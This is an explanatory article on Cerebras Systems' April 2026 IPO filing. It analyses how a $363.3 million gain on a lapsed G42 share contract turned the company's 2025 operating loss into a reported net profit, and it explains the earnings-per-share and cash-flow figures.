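# Cerebras's 2025 swing to profit in its April 2026 IPO filing

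## Cerebras, its April 2026 filing and how to read an income statement

Cerebras Systems, a company in Sunnyvale, California, designs chips and computers for artificial intelligence. On 17 April 2026 it filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The filing reports net income of $237.8 million on revenue of $510.0 million for 2025, after a net loss of $481.6 million in 2024. The company's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $145.9 million in 2025, and it made a profit only because of gains from outside its ordinary business, nearly all of them on a single contract involving its own shares.

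### What the company sells

Chipmakers normally print many identical chips on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into one processor. According to the final prospectus for the share sale (Cerebras, 2026), the current model, the WSE-3, has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, roughly that of a dinner plate, and is 58 times larger than the leading graphics chip.

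AI work constantly moves data between the parts of a computer that calculate and the parts that store results. When hundreds of separate chips share a job, much of that data has to cross cables and switches, which takes time and electricity. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a wafer so that more of the data stays on the silicon. Every wafer has flaws, and a bigger chip is more likely to contain one and would normally have to be thrown away, so Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes the work around the bad ones.

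The company sells these machines for training and inference. Training is teaching an AI model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal parameters. Inference is using the trained model to respond to new inputs, such as a user's question. Cerebras now presents itself mainly as a supplier of fast inference, which it says is up to 15 times faster than on systems built on graphics chips. In the press release on the April filing, Cerebras (2026) adds that such comparisons rest on third-party benchmarks or internal tests and vary with the model and the workload.

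Revenue comes under two headings in the accounts:

- **Hardware** brought in $358.4 million in 2025, about 70% of the total. A customer buys complete systems, each with a wafer-sized chip plus its power supply and cooling, and installs them in its own data centre.
- **Cloud and other services** brought in $151.6 million. Some customers reserve computing capacity on Cerebras machines for a fixed term and pay whether they use it or not, while others pay by the token, the small unit of text that a language model handles. This heading also includes software support, the running of customers' own clusters and the building of custom models.

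Cerebras generally records revenue from a hardware sale when the system ships or arrives, or when the customer formally accepts it, so one large delivery can lift a whole quarter's revenue. It records most service revenue gradually over the life of the contract.

Cerebras's revenue grew quickly from a small base, rising from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. The 76% increase in 2025 was a much smaller percentage than in either of the previous two years, but revenue grew by slightly more in dollars than it had in 2024 ($220 million against $212 million).

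### Two attempts at a listing

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, usually on Form S-1. Cerebras has been through this process twice.

Cerebras sent the SEC a confidential draft, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), on 17 June 2024. It announced the first public S-1 at the end of September that year but never set a price or a number of shares. On 3 October 2025 it asked to withdraw the filing, days after raising $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). The trade press attributes the failure of the first attempt to the company's ties with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that is both a customer and an investor. G42 and the Mohamed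 bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, together accounted for 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

After a short pause, Cerebras filed confidentially again on 22 December 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026). It filed the public S-1 on 17 April 2026, leaving the price and number of shares blank. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 4 May, first gave these figures, with 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. The final prospectus, dated 13 May, offered 30 million shares at $185 each. That came to $5.55 billion before fees, well over twice Renaissance Capital's $2 billion estimate from a month earlier. Trading began on 14 May, according to Kansal's (2026) research article for S&P Global.

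The terms of the sale therefore changed a good deal between April and May, but the annual results for 2025 and 2024 stayed the same. The income statement in Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary*, the opening part of the April S-1, matches the one in the final prospectus line for line, so a reader can use the later, fuller document to judge the April figures.

### How far to trust the figures

Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, the document that goes to buyers of the shares. It must describe the business and its risks, the planned use of the money, the management and its pay, the main shareholders, and dealings between the company and people or firms close to it. It must also contain financial statements with notes, and a section in which management explains the results. Contracts and other exhibits are in the rest of the S-1.

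The cover of the prospectus carries a warning that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the document is "truthful or complete", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Until the SEC declares a registration statement effective, the company may not sell the shares, and it can still change the text.

BDO audited Cerebras's 2024 statements, and KPMG audited those for 2025. Each firm concluded that the accounts present the company's position and results fairly "in all material respects", which means free of errors large enough to matter to an investor. A change of auditor shortly before a listing deserves a second look, but Cerebras reports no disagreement with BDO over accounting or the scope of the audit, and BDO's reports for 2023 and 2024 contained no reservations.

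The prospectus includes full income statements for only two years, 2024 and 2025. Cerebras is an "emerging growth company", a status open to newly listed companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion, so it may present two years of audited statements instead of the three that larger companies normally present. The prospectus also gives revenue and gross margin for 2022 and 2023.

The same status also exempts Cerebras from having an auditor report on its internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its books are right. The company discloses several material weaknesses, which are flaws in these controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a material error going unnoticed. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report after the listing, describes them most fully. Controls over the software used for the accounts were inadequate. Duties were not sufficiently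 separate, which in general raises the risk that one person can both enter and approve a transaction. The company also had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations. The weak areas included revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts), inventory, data centre assets and the administration of the company's own shares. Management concluded that the problems had caused no material misstatement, but that its disclosure controls were still not effective on 31 March 2026.

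These weaknesses call for care in reading the annual figures, but they aren't a reason to disbelieve them, because the auditors tested the yearly totals themselves and accepted them. The weaknesses matter more for unaudited numbers, such as the quarterly results in the same prospectus, and for timing, since a sale recorded a few weeks early or late can shift into a different period.

### The income statement, line by line

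An income statement starts with revenue from customers and subtracts costs in stages, so each subtotal shows the profit or loss after a different set of costs. Cerebras prepares its statements under GAAP, the US accounting rules that audited statements must follow. It also publishes its own measures, which leave out certain items, and one of these shows a loss for 2025 instead of a profit. The GAAP figures below are in millions of dollars, with losses and net expenses in brackets.

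| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 510.0 | 290.3 |
| Gross profit | 199.1 | 122.7 |
| Operating loss | (145.9) | (101.4) |
| Other income (expense), net | 390.7 | (378.2) |
| Income tax expense | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Net income (loss) | 237.8 | (481.6) |

**Revenue** is the value of the products and services Cerebras delivered during the year. It can differ from the cash the company received that year, because some customers pay long before delivery and others pay afterward.

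**Gross profit** is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold. For hardware, that cost includes wafers from outside factories, assembly, shipping and warranty repairs. For cloud services, it is mostly data centres, equipment and staff. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Cerebras's gross margin was 39.0% in 2025, down from 42.3% in 2024. A company with a thin gross margin has little revenue left for other expenses, even if it grows fast.

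**Operating loss** is the amount by which spending on research and development, sales and marketing, and administration exceeds gross profit. These expenses came to $344.9 million in 2025. Research and development alone was $243.3 million, more than the entire gross profit. Operating loss is the closest measure of whether the business made money, because it leaves out taxes and financial gains and losses. It is an imperfect measure for a young chip company because GAAP treats most research spending as a cost of the year in which it occurs, even when the resulting product will sell for years.

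**Other income or expense** covers income and expenses from outside the company's main business, such as interest on its cash. It also includes changes in the value of certain contracts, which a company must restate at current value on each reporting date. The company records a loss when such a contract becomes more of a burden and a gain when the burden disappears, even if no money changes hands. Cerebras had one very large contract of this kind, an obligation to sell preferred shares at a price fixed earlier, which produced a loss of $401.3 million in 2024 and a gain of $363.3 million in 2025.

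**Income tax** is small in both years and explains almost nothing about the turnaround.

**Net income** is the bottom line of the income statement, the total after all the items above it are added or subtracted. It is the broadest of these measures and so the easiest to misread, because a dollar from the end of a share contract counts the same as a dollar from selling computers.

For every $100 of revenue in 2025, Cerebras spent $61 on direct costs, leaving $39. It spent about $68 on research, sales and administration, resulting in an operating loss of $29. Other income added $77, and after a little over $1 in tax, net income was $47. Few businesses keep that much of their revenue, and Cerebras did so only because of the other income.

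Net income improved by $719.4 million from 2024 to 2025 because other income swung by $769.0 million in the company's favour. The operating loss grew by $44.4 million and tax rose by $5.1 million, which offset part of that gain.

None of this makes the reported profit false. It is the figure that GAAP produces, and KPMG accepted it. But it is a poor guide to how the company is doing, and anyone who wants to judge the turnaround has further checks to make:

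- **Which profit figure to use.** On the day of the filing, Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) put net income at $87.9 million. That is the part of the $237.8 million that the accounts assign to common shares.
- **What is left without the gain on the share contract.** The other party was G42, and the history of the contract involves a US national security review.
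- **Whether the business made money on any reasonable measure,** including cash and the company's own adjusted figures.
- **Whether a profit could last,** now that the company has taken on much larger contracts and the costs of fulfilling them.
- **How outsiders read the numbers before the listing.** They did not agree even on the basic point: where Bloomberg reported a profit, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* called the company unprofitable.

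## Choosing between the two profit figures

Cerebras's 2025 income statement shows net income of $237.8 million and, three lines below, net income attributable to common shareholders of $87.9 million. The $150.0 million difference is the part of the profit that Cerebras assigned to its preferred shares in its accounts. The company did not spend that money or pay it to anyone.

SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) and Bloomberg both reported the smaller figure. Cerebras uses the larger one where it describes the year in words in the April S-1. The larger figure is the right choice for most purposes, because the smaller one is a step in calculating earnings per share and makes little sense outside that calculation.

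### Why preferred shares have a claim on the profit

Before the listing, Cerebras had two main kinds of share. Investors in its funding rounds, from Series A to Series G in autumn 2025, received preferred shares, while staff with stock options could buy common shares. If someone buys the company or it closes down, preferred holders can receive the original price of each share before common holders receive anything, or what a common share would get if that is more. They can also swap each preferred share for one common share at any time.

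The preferred holders' right to dividends matters for the profit figures. Under the terms in the notes to Cerebras's accounts, preferred holders would receive their own dividend first, if the board declared one. They would then share any further dividend with common holders, as if each preferred share were a common share. Accountants call a share like this a participating security. If Cerebras paid out its whole profit, the common holders would have to split it with the preferred holders, so profit per common share has to allow for that.

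The preferred holders' part is large because they held most of the company. At the end of 2025 there were 113.3 million preferred shares and 57.9 million common shares.

### Dividing the 2025 profit

Cerebras calculates the split using the two-class method. Deloitte's guide *Two-Class Method of Calculating EPS* (earnings per share) reprints the US rule and comments on it. Note 7 to Cerebras's accounts shows the calculation, with the numbers needed to redo it. Dollar amounts and share counts below are in thousands, except per-share amounts.

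1. Start with net income, $237,827.
2. Subtract dividends for the year. Cerebras declared none. Its preferred dividends are also non-cumulative, which means that a dividend the board skips does not build up as a claim for later. Nothing comes off at this step.
3. Count the shares as an average over the year, so that shares issued late in the year carry less weight. The averages were 53,616 common shares and 91,491 preferred shares, or 145,107 together.
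4. Share out the profit as if the company had paid all of it in dividends. Each share gets $237,827 ÷ 145,107, or about $1.64. The preferred shares together get $149,952 and the common shares get $87,875.
5. Divide the common part by the number of common shares: $87,875 ÷ 53,616 = $1.64. This is basic earnings per share.

Note 7 gives the results of the fourth step without showing the division, but both amounts can be reproduced from the share counts to the nearest thousand dollars. The split is therefore proportional to the number of shares, with 63% going to the preferred stock and 37% to the common.

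Averaging the share counts over the year changes the split of the profit somewhat, because the 30.4 million Series G shares that Cerebras issued in September and October 2025 count for only part of the year. Under the 31 December share counts, the common shares would have received about a third of the profit. Deloitte explicitly says that companies should use the average, not the year-end count.

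The payout in the fourth step is hypothetical. The rule requires companies to calculate it "despite its pro forma nature", and Deloitte adds that this applies even if a company does not intend to pay a dividend or may not legally pay one. Cerebras had never paid a cash dividend by the end of 2025. Elsewhere in its accounts, the company does not split the profit. The accumulated deficit, the total of past losses less past profits, fell from $1,143.2 million to $905.3 million during the year, a drop equal to the full net income. The cash flow statement also starts from $237.8 million.

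### Why diluted earnings start from the whole profit

Companies must also publish diluted earnings per share. *Earnings per share* (2025), a guide from the accounting firm EY, describes this figure as basic earnings adjusted for common shares that the company might have to issue. For Cerebras, these are the shares preferred holders would get by converting and the shares option holders could buy. Adding them to the common shares gives 53,616 + 91,491 + 26,714 = 171,821 thousand shares. Dividing the profit of $237,827 thousand by this total gives $1.38 per share.

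The diluted calculation uses the company's whole profit, while the basic calculation used only $87.9 million of it. The diluted calculation assumes the preferred holders have already swapped their shares for common ones, either at the start of the year or on the day of issue if that was later. After the swap, there are no preferred shares left to set $150.0 million aside for, so that amount goes back into the profit for common shareholders. Dividing $87.9 million by 171.8 million shares gives $0.51, which is wrong because it leaves out the preferred holders' part of the profit but still counts the common shares they received in the swap.

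Converting the preferred shares leaves profit per share at $1.64, because the basic calculation already assigned that amount to each of them. The entire drop to $1.38 comes from the options.

For options, accountants use the treasury stock method. They assume that the holders pay the agreed price for their shares and that the company spends this money buying back shares at the average market price, then count only the net increase. In a worked example for a similar kind of award, EY starts with 200 share units and assumed proceeds of $180. At $5 a share, the company could buy back 36 shares, so 164 are added to the count. Cerebras's options add a lot of shares because they are cheap to exercise, so the assumed proceeds buy back few shares. The options outstanding at the end of 2025 had an average exercise price of $4.97, while the company was paying staff $36.23 a share in a buyback that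 autumn.

Even the diluted count is well below the number of shares that could exist after the listing. It leaves out staff share awards that depended on the company going public, the 30 million new shares in the offering, and a warrant that lets OpenAI, a major customer, buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing if it meets certain conditions. So $1.38 reflects the 2025 share structure and is a poor guide to what a buyer in May 2026 would own.

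### The same sums for 2024

| Thousands, except per share | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Net income (loss) | $237,827 | $(481,602) |
| Less: part assigned to preferred shares | 149,952 | none |
| Less: deemed dividend | none | 3,182 |
| Net income (loss) attributable to common shareholders | $87,875 | $(484,784) |
| Average common shares, basic | 53,616 | 48,972 |
| Basic earnings (loss) per share | $1.64 | $(9.90) |
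| Average shares, diluted | 171,821 | 48,972 |
| Diluted earnings (loss) per share | $1.38 | $(9.90) |

In 2024, the loss for common shareholders was slightly larger than the company's net loss because of a $3.2 million deemed dividend. A deemed dividend is value that passes to some shareholders without a formal payout, and accountants treat it like a dividend. When Cerebras issued Series F-1 preferred shares, it moved $3.2 million on its books from the common shareholders' side to the preferred shares, without affecting net loss. The accounting firm PwC notes that when a company is already losing money, a preferred dividend increases the loss for common shareholders.

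The preferred shares took none of the 2024 loss. Under the US rule, a participating security shares in losses only if its terms require the holder to put in more money to cover them, or if losses reduce the amount the company owes the holder under those terms. Deloitte says most participating securities meet neither condition, and EY calls obligations to share losses rare.

As is usual for preferred shares, Cerebras's give their holders a claim in a liquidation to at least the shares' original price, however much the company loses. At the end of 2024, after a loss of $484.8 million, that claim was still the full $808.3 million. The common shares therefore carried the entire loss, which came to $9.90 a share across 48.97 million shares.

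Diluted loss per share is also $9.90 because accounting rules don't let a company reduce its loss per share by counting shares that do not yet exist. Cerebras therefore left out 119.3 million potential shares. Including them would have cut the loss to about $3 a share.

The common shareholders' line includes the whole 2024 loss but only 37% of the 2025 profit. If the preferred shares had taken the same proportion of the 2024 loss as of the 2025 profit, the common shareholders' part of the loss would have been roughly $178 million instead of $481.6 million, before the deemed dividend. Both published figures are correct under the rules, but the change from one year to the next partly reflects the different treatment of profits and losses.

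### Which figure to use

Net income is the figure to use for any question about the company as a whole, such as whether it made a profit, how that profit compares with revenue, or how much it changed from 2024. Cerebras calls net income or loss its "primary measure of profit or loss", and its chief executive reviews it every quarter. Net income was 47% of revenue in 2025, while $87.9 million is 17%. The 17% figure compares all of the revenue with only part of the profit, though it may be tempting because it looks more normal for a hardware company.

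The $87.9 million is the part of the 2025 profit that belonged, on paper, to the common shares that existed that year, and its proper use is in calculating the $1.64 per share. The per-share figures are suited to comparing the share price with earnings. To compare the value of the whole company with its profit, $237.8 million is the better figure because that value includes the shares of the former preferred holders.

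The distinction also ended with the listing. All of Cerebras's preferred shares convert automatically into common shares in a listing that raises at least $500 million, and this one raised more than ten times that. Buyers in the offering therefore joined a company whose preferred holders no longer had a separate claim. The April S-1 has an empty row for a per-share figure that accounts for the conversion and the cost of staff share awards that the listing would trigger. Cerebras labelled that row "pro forma net loss per share", which suggests that it expected the extra cost to wipe out the 2025 profit.

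### Mistakes to avoid

The smaller figure, $87.9 million, still includes a share of the unusual items in the larger one. The two-class method divides net income among shareholders regardless of its source, so the common shares receive 37% of everything in it. That includes about $134 million of the $363.3 million gain on the share contract with G42. Because this exceeds $87.9 million, the other items in the common shares' portion add up to a loss.

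The $237.8 million profit includes the whole gain, so it is wrong to describe it as "excluding one-offs." Cerebras also had no one-time charge of $150.0 million that would explain the lower profit figure. Its own adjusted measure, which excludes the gain and stock-based pay, is a loss of $75.7 million.

Another error is to take one year's figure from each line. The matching pairs are a profit of $237.8 million after a loss of $481.6 million, or $87.9 million after a loss of $484.8 million. The two loss figures are so close that a mixed pair is easy to miss. Compared with the first matching pair, setting $237.8 million against $484.8 million overstates the improvement by $3.2 million, while setting $87.9 million against $481.6 million understates it by about $150 million.

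Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE each took both years' figures from the same line of the accounts, so their comparisons are consistent, but their wording is less precise. Bloomberg called the $87.9 million "net income" and the $484.8 million a "net loss", which are the accounts' terms for the other pair of figures. SiliconANGLE wrote only of a profit and a loss. A reader who then opened the S-1 would find a net income nearly three times as large and might reasonably wonder which figure was wrong.

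## Taking out the gain on the G42 share contract

Both 2025 profit figures depend on a $363.3 million gain from a contract to sell preferred shares to G42. Without the gain, Cerebras would have reported a net loss of $125.5 million.

The same contract caused most of the loss in 2024. Without it, that year's loss shrinks from $481.6 million to $80.3 million. Excluding the contract's effect from both years, Cerebras lost $45.2 million more in 2025 than in 2024.

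### What G42 agreed to buy

In May 2024 Cerebras agreed to sell investors up to 27.3 million new Series F-1 preferred shares, and in July it raised the total to 28.6 million. An affiliate of G42 was to buy 22,851,296 of these for $335 million, or $14.66 each, if regulators approved. Other investors bought the remaining 5.8 million at the same price between July and September 2024, for $85.0 million. Note 12 to the accounts in the final prospectus sets out these terms and how the deal ended.

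Cerebras' *Dilution* (2024), part of the company's first S-1, describes G42 as having committed to buy the shares by 15 April 2025. It also reports that G42 paid $27.74 a share for about 1.4 million Series F preferred shares in November 2021. The price G42 agreed to in 2024 was 47% lower.

G42 also received an option to buy more shares at 17.5% below their market value. The option would take effect only if G42, or others acting at its direction, ordered between $500 million and $5 billion of additional computing equipment. G42 could then spend an amount equal to 10% of those orders on discounted shares, so a $500 million order would have let it spend $50 million.

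### Why a promise to sell shares can produce a loss

A company does not normally record a profit or loss when it sells its own shares. The G42 contract was different because Cerebras fixed the price long before the sale was due, and the value of the shares changed in the meantime. Accountants call an agreement like this a forward contract.

Suppose a private company promises to sell an investor 100 shares a year from now at $10 each. The shares are worth $10 on the day of signing, so the contract favours neither side and the company records nothing.

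Six months later the shares are worth $16 each. The company still has to accept $1,000 for shares it could sell elsewhere for $1,600, so it records a $600 liability and a $600 loss. If the value then rises to $21, the liability grows to $1,100 and the company records another $500 loss. The company has paid nothing, and it may even be doing well, since the losses arise only because its shares have become more valuable.

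The contract can then end in one of two ways:

- **The investor buys the shares.** The company receives $1,000 and hands over shares worth $2,100. It moves the $1,100 from liabilities to the part of the balance sheet that records its share capital. It records no gain, so the earlier losses of $1,100 stand.
- **The deal lapses.** The company receives no money and issues no shares. It no longer owes anyone a cheap sale, so it removes the $1,100 liability and records a gain of $1,100, which cancels the earlier losses.

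The company therefore reports a higher profit in the case where it receives less cash.

Only some agreements to sell shares are classed as liabilities. Cerebras does not explain in Note 12 why it classed the G42 contract as one, but it probably did so because holders of its preferred shares could demand their money back in certain takeovers, which makes those shares more like debt than ordinary stock is.

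### The amounts in the accounts

Cerebras valued its forward contracts at zero when it signed them in May 2024. It then recorded losses on them of $30.3 million in the second quarter, $296.9 million in the third and $74.0 million in the fourth, or $401.3 million in all.

The size of these losses depended almost entirely on the estimated value of one preferred share. Cerebras was private, so its shares had no market price, and it combined two methods to estimate their value. One uses an option-pricing formula to divide the estimated value of the company among its classes of shares. The other estimates the shares' value in several possible futures, including a stock market listing, and weights each value by the probability of that future.

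The estimated liability per share rose from a little under $16 at the end of June 2024 to about $27.30 at the end of September and $30.56 at the end of December. Cerebras gives no reason in Note 12 for the third-quarter jump. Part of the explanation may be that it filed publicly for its first listing at the end of that quarter, since a greater chance of a listing would have raised the estimate.

In September 2024 one of the other investors completed its purchase. Cerebras then valued the shares at $27.02 each, compared with a purchase price of $14.66, and moved $37.9 million from the forward contract liability to preferred stock. As in the first ending of the invented example, this produced no gain.

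That left a liability of $363.3 million at the end of 2024, all of it for G42's shares and equal to 30% of the company's total liabilities. Multiplying the $15.90 difference between $30.56 and $14.66 by 22,851,296 shares gives the same amount as the balance sheet, to the nearest thousand dollars.

The match means the valuation included no deduction for the chance that the sale would fall through. The US government was still reviewing G42's purchase at the time, and an outsider valuing the contract would probably have allowed for the risk of a refusal. That would have lowered the liability at the end of 2024, reducing that year's loss and the 2025 gain by the same amount.

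The 2025 profit is therefore unusually sensitive to Cerebras's estimate of its share value on 31 December 2024. Each dollar on that estimate added about $22.9 million to the 2025 gain. If Cerebras had estimated about $20.15 a share instead of $30.56, it would have broken even for the year. The higher estimate does not look too high, given that investors in the Series G round paid $36.23 a share nine months later. But because the profit depends on an appraisal of unlisted shares, it deserves less weight than a profit from sales.

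Cerebras recorded no change in the liability in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter it removed all $363.3 million and recorded the same amount as a gain on extinguishment. Extinguishment means taking a liability off the books because the obligation has ended.

Over 2024 and 2025, the losses of $401.3 million and the gain of $363.3 million net to a loss of $37.9 million. This equals the amount that Cerebras moved to preferred stock in September 2024, which was the discount on the shares that the other investor actually bought. In 2025, Cerebras reversed everything it had recorded in 2024 on G42's part of the contract.

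None of these entries involved cash. In its cash flow statement, Cerebras adds the $401.3 million back to the 2024 loss and subtracts the $363.3 million from the 2025 profit to calculate the cash its operations produced. The only cash involved would have been the $335 million from G42, which Cerebras never received.

### How the obligation ended

The share sale needed regulatory approval because G42 is a foreign company and Cerebras makes advanced chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews takeovers and some minority stakes for risks to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels Understanding CFIUS* (2024) lists the conditions for reviewing a minority stake. The US business must deal in critical technology, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the foreign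 investor must gain a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay* put G42's prospective stake at more than 5%. Based on the share count at the end of 2024, the stake would have been about 14%, excluding staff options.

G42's history made the review more delicate. The company had close ties with the Chinese telecoms group Huawei until Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). To get that investment cleared, G42 had to cut those ties and sign a national security agreement with the United States. Members of Congress had also worried about G42's connections to China, according to NBC Miami.

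Cerebras and G42 jointly notified CFIUS of the purchase in July 2024. In September they changed the shares that G42 would buy from Series F-1 to a new non-voting Series F-2, which otherwise had the same rights. They argued that buying non-voting shares needed no review, and asked to withdraw their notice.

CFIUS took about six months to agree. The conditions Mayer Brown lists suggest why the change might not have settled the matter at once, since an investor without a vote can still have a board seat, technical information or influence over decisions. On 25 March 2025, CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported that the review was still holding up the listing.

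CFIUS allowed the withdrawal two days later. By then, Cerebras states, the two companies had agreed in principle to three changes:

- They would remove G42 from the existing share agreement.
- If G42 still wanted to invest, they would sign a new agreement for non-voting preferred shares.
- They would remove the commitments on price and volume from a separate agreement of May 2024, under which G42 had promised to buy about $1.43 billion of equipment and services.

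Cerebras adds that CFIUS granted the request on the basis of these assurances.

This neither refused nor approved the purchase, although some coverage treated it as an approval. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported the company's statement that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* went further and reported that the investment was "finally going through". G42 never made the purchase. The deadline of 15 April passed, and the companies signed no new agreement.

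Cerebras gives the missed deadline as the reason for the extinguishment. But the agreement only allowed either side to terminate if the sale had not closed by 15 April; it did not end automatically. The companies formally removed G42 only in the third quarter of 2025, when they also cancelled its option and the rest of the May 2024 purchase agreement. Cerebras could arguably have booked the gain in that quarter instead. The annual figure would be the same, because the liability was $363.3 million at the start of the year and zero at the end, and Cerebras had neither paid G42 nor issued it shares under the contract.

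Cerebras does not say that CFIUS blocked the sale, and it does not explain in Note 12 why the companies failed to sign a new agreement. The review very probably contributed, because it took up most of the time between the signing and the deadline and left the companies 19 days to negotiate and close a replacement. But Cerebras also had a strong motive to let the deal lapse, since it would have been selling shares for less than half of what it thought they were worth. G42 had an equally strong motive to go ahead. We can only guess which of these factors decided the matter.

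Cerebras would have booked part of the gain too early if it still owed G42 something for the shares after April 2025. Note 12 records no such debt, but a clause in the first S-1 could have created one. According to Cerebras' *Risk Factors* (2024), if CFIUS or the President prevented the purchase, the two companies would try in good faith to agree on "a suitable economic solution" reflecting what G42 would have received from the shares. The clause probably never applied, because the government let the companies withdraw their notice and did not forbid the deal.

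G42 did receive shares later. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported on 22 December that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. That same month, however, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant for 1.9 million shares at one cent each, which G42 exercised in January 2026. Cerebras treats the warrant as a customer incentive, and its notes on the two contracts do not describe it as compensation for the lost purchase.

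### From the 2024 loss to the 2025 profit

The table accounts for the $719.4 million improvement in net income, in millions of dollars, with items that reduced the result in brackets.

| | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Net loss, 2024 | (481.6) |
| No repeat of the 2024 loss on the share contract | 401.3 |
| Gain on the share contract in 2025 | 363.3 |
| Larger operating loss | (44.4) |
| Higher income tax | (5.1) |
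| More interest and dividend income | 3.6 |
| Other small items | 0.8 |
| Net income, 2025 | 237.8 |

The amounts differ from the total by $0.1 million because of rounding.

The two contract lines add up to $764.6 million, which is more than the entire improvement, because everything else made the result $45.2 million worse. A little over half of the contract's contribution came from the absence of the 2024 loss. Even if the contract had produced no gain in 2025, the net result would still have improved by $356.1 million, also for reasons unrelated to selling computers.

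The adjustment therefore has to cover both years. With the contract taken out of both, the loss grew by 56%, from $80.3 million in 2024 to $125.5 million in 2025. Adjusting only 2025 would mean comparing the $125.5 million with the reported 2024 loss of $481.6 million, which would make it look as if the company had cut its losses by almost three quarters.

Tax makes little difference to this adjustment, which assumes, as Cerebras does in its own adjusted figures, that the gain did not affect the company's tax bill. The 2025 bill was $7.1 million, so even if all of it had come from the gain, the loss without the contract would still have been $118.5 million.

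One argument for leaving the gain in is that the lapse of the contract benefited the other shareholders. The block reserved for G42 would have brought in $335 million under the contract, compared with about $828 million at the Series G price of $36.23 a share. By not selling to G42, the company avoided issuing those shares at a large discount.

But this benefits the owners of the company's shares and is little evidence of whether its products make money. It also cannot recur, because the liability is now zero. Cerebras calls the gain "one-time" in its discussion of cash flows. Perhaps the best argument for taking the gain out is that Cerebras would have reported a loss if G42 had bought its shares. If the purchase had happened on 15 April 2025, with the shares' estimated value still at $30.56, Cerebras would have had $335 million more in the bank and would have moved the $363.3 million liability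 to preferred stock. With the same customers, sales and costs, its net loss for the year would have been about $125.5 million.

Cerebras's own adjusted measure, the non-GAAP net loss, is smaller than the loss calculated here because it also excludes stock-based pay, which was $49.8 million in 2025. Stock-based pay is a recurring cost of employing people, while the share contract was a single transaction with an investor, so a reader can accept one adjustment without the other.

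### One profitable quarter

Cerebras made a net profit in only one quarter of 2025. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with losses in brackets. The last column is the net result minus the effect of the G42 share contract. The quarterly figures are unaudited, but they add up to the audited totals for each year.

| Quarter | Share contract | Net income (loss) | Without the contract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
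| First, 2024 | none | (15.8) | (15.8) |
| Second, 2024 | (30.3) | (50.9) | (20.5) |
| Third, 2024 | (296.9) | (309.3) | (12.4) |
| Fourth, 2024 | (74.0) | (105.7) | (31.6) |
| First, 2025 | none | (23.9) | (23.9) |
| Second, 2025 | 363.3 | 309.5 | (53.8) |
| Third, 2025 | none | (22.2) | (22.2) |
| Fourth, 2025 | none | (25.6) | (25.6) |

Cerebras made a profit of $309.5 million in the second quarter of 2025 and lost a combined $71.7 million in the other three quarters. In the second half of the year, when the contract no longer affected the accounts, it lost between $22 million and $26 million a quarter.

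Removing the contract also changes how the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025 rank. The third quarter of 2024 has the largest reported loss, but the smallest loss without the contract. The second quarter of 2025 has the only reported profit, which came from the gain on the contract. Without that gain, it has the largest loss of the eight. Its operating loss, $57.2 million, was also the largest.

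## Checking whether the business itself made money

Cerebras's operating loss grew from $101.4 million to $145.9 million in 2025, while revenue rose 76%. The loss fell from 34.9% to 28.6% of revenue. Excluding stock-based pay from both years, however, it grew as a share of revenue.

Cerebras's operations generated $452.0 million in cash in 2024 despite its large net loss, then used $10.1 million in 2025 despite its reported profit. This was mainly because customers paid in 2024 for products that Cerebras delivered in 2025.

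### Why the operating loss grew

Gross profit rose by $76.3 million in 2025, but operating expenses rose by $120.8 million, so the operating loss grew by $44.4 million. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with losses in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 510.0 | 290.3 | +219.7 |
| Gross profit | 199.1 | 122.7 | +76.3 |
| Research and development | 243.3 | 158.2 | +85.1 |
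| Sales and marketing | 70.6 | 21.0 | +49.7 |
| General and administrative | 31.0 | 45.0 | −14.0 |
| Operating loss | (145.9) | (101.4) | (44.4) |

For each extra dollar of revenue, Cerebras earned about 35 cents more in gross profit and spent about 55 cents more on research, sales and administration. At its 2025 gross margin and expenses, it would have needed about $884 million in revenue to break even on operations, 73% more than it had.

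Research and development spending rose 54%, which Cerebras attributes mainly to pay and benefits for a larger staff. Revenue grew faster, so this spending fell from 54.5% of revenue to 47.7%. But the stock-based pay included in it fell from $41.4 million to $32.2 million, while the rest grew 81%, slightly faster than revenue. The rest covers the design and testing of new chips as well as salaries, and the accounts don't show how much was spent on products that Cerebras has yet to sell.

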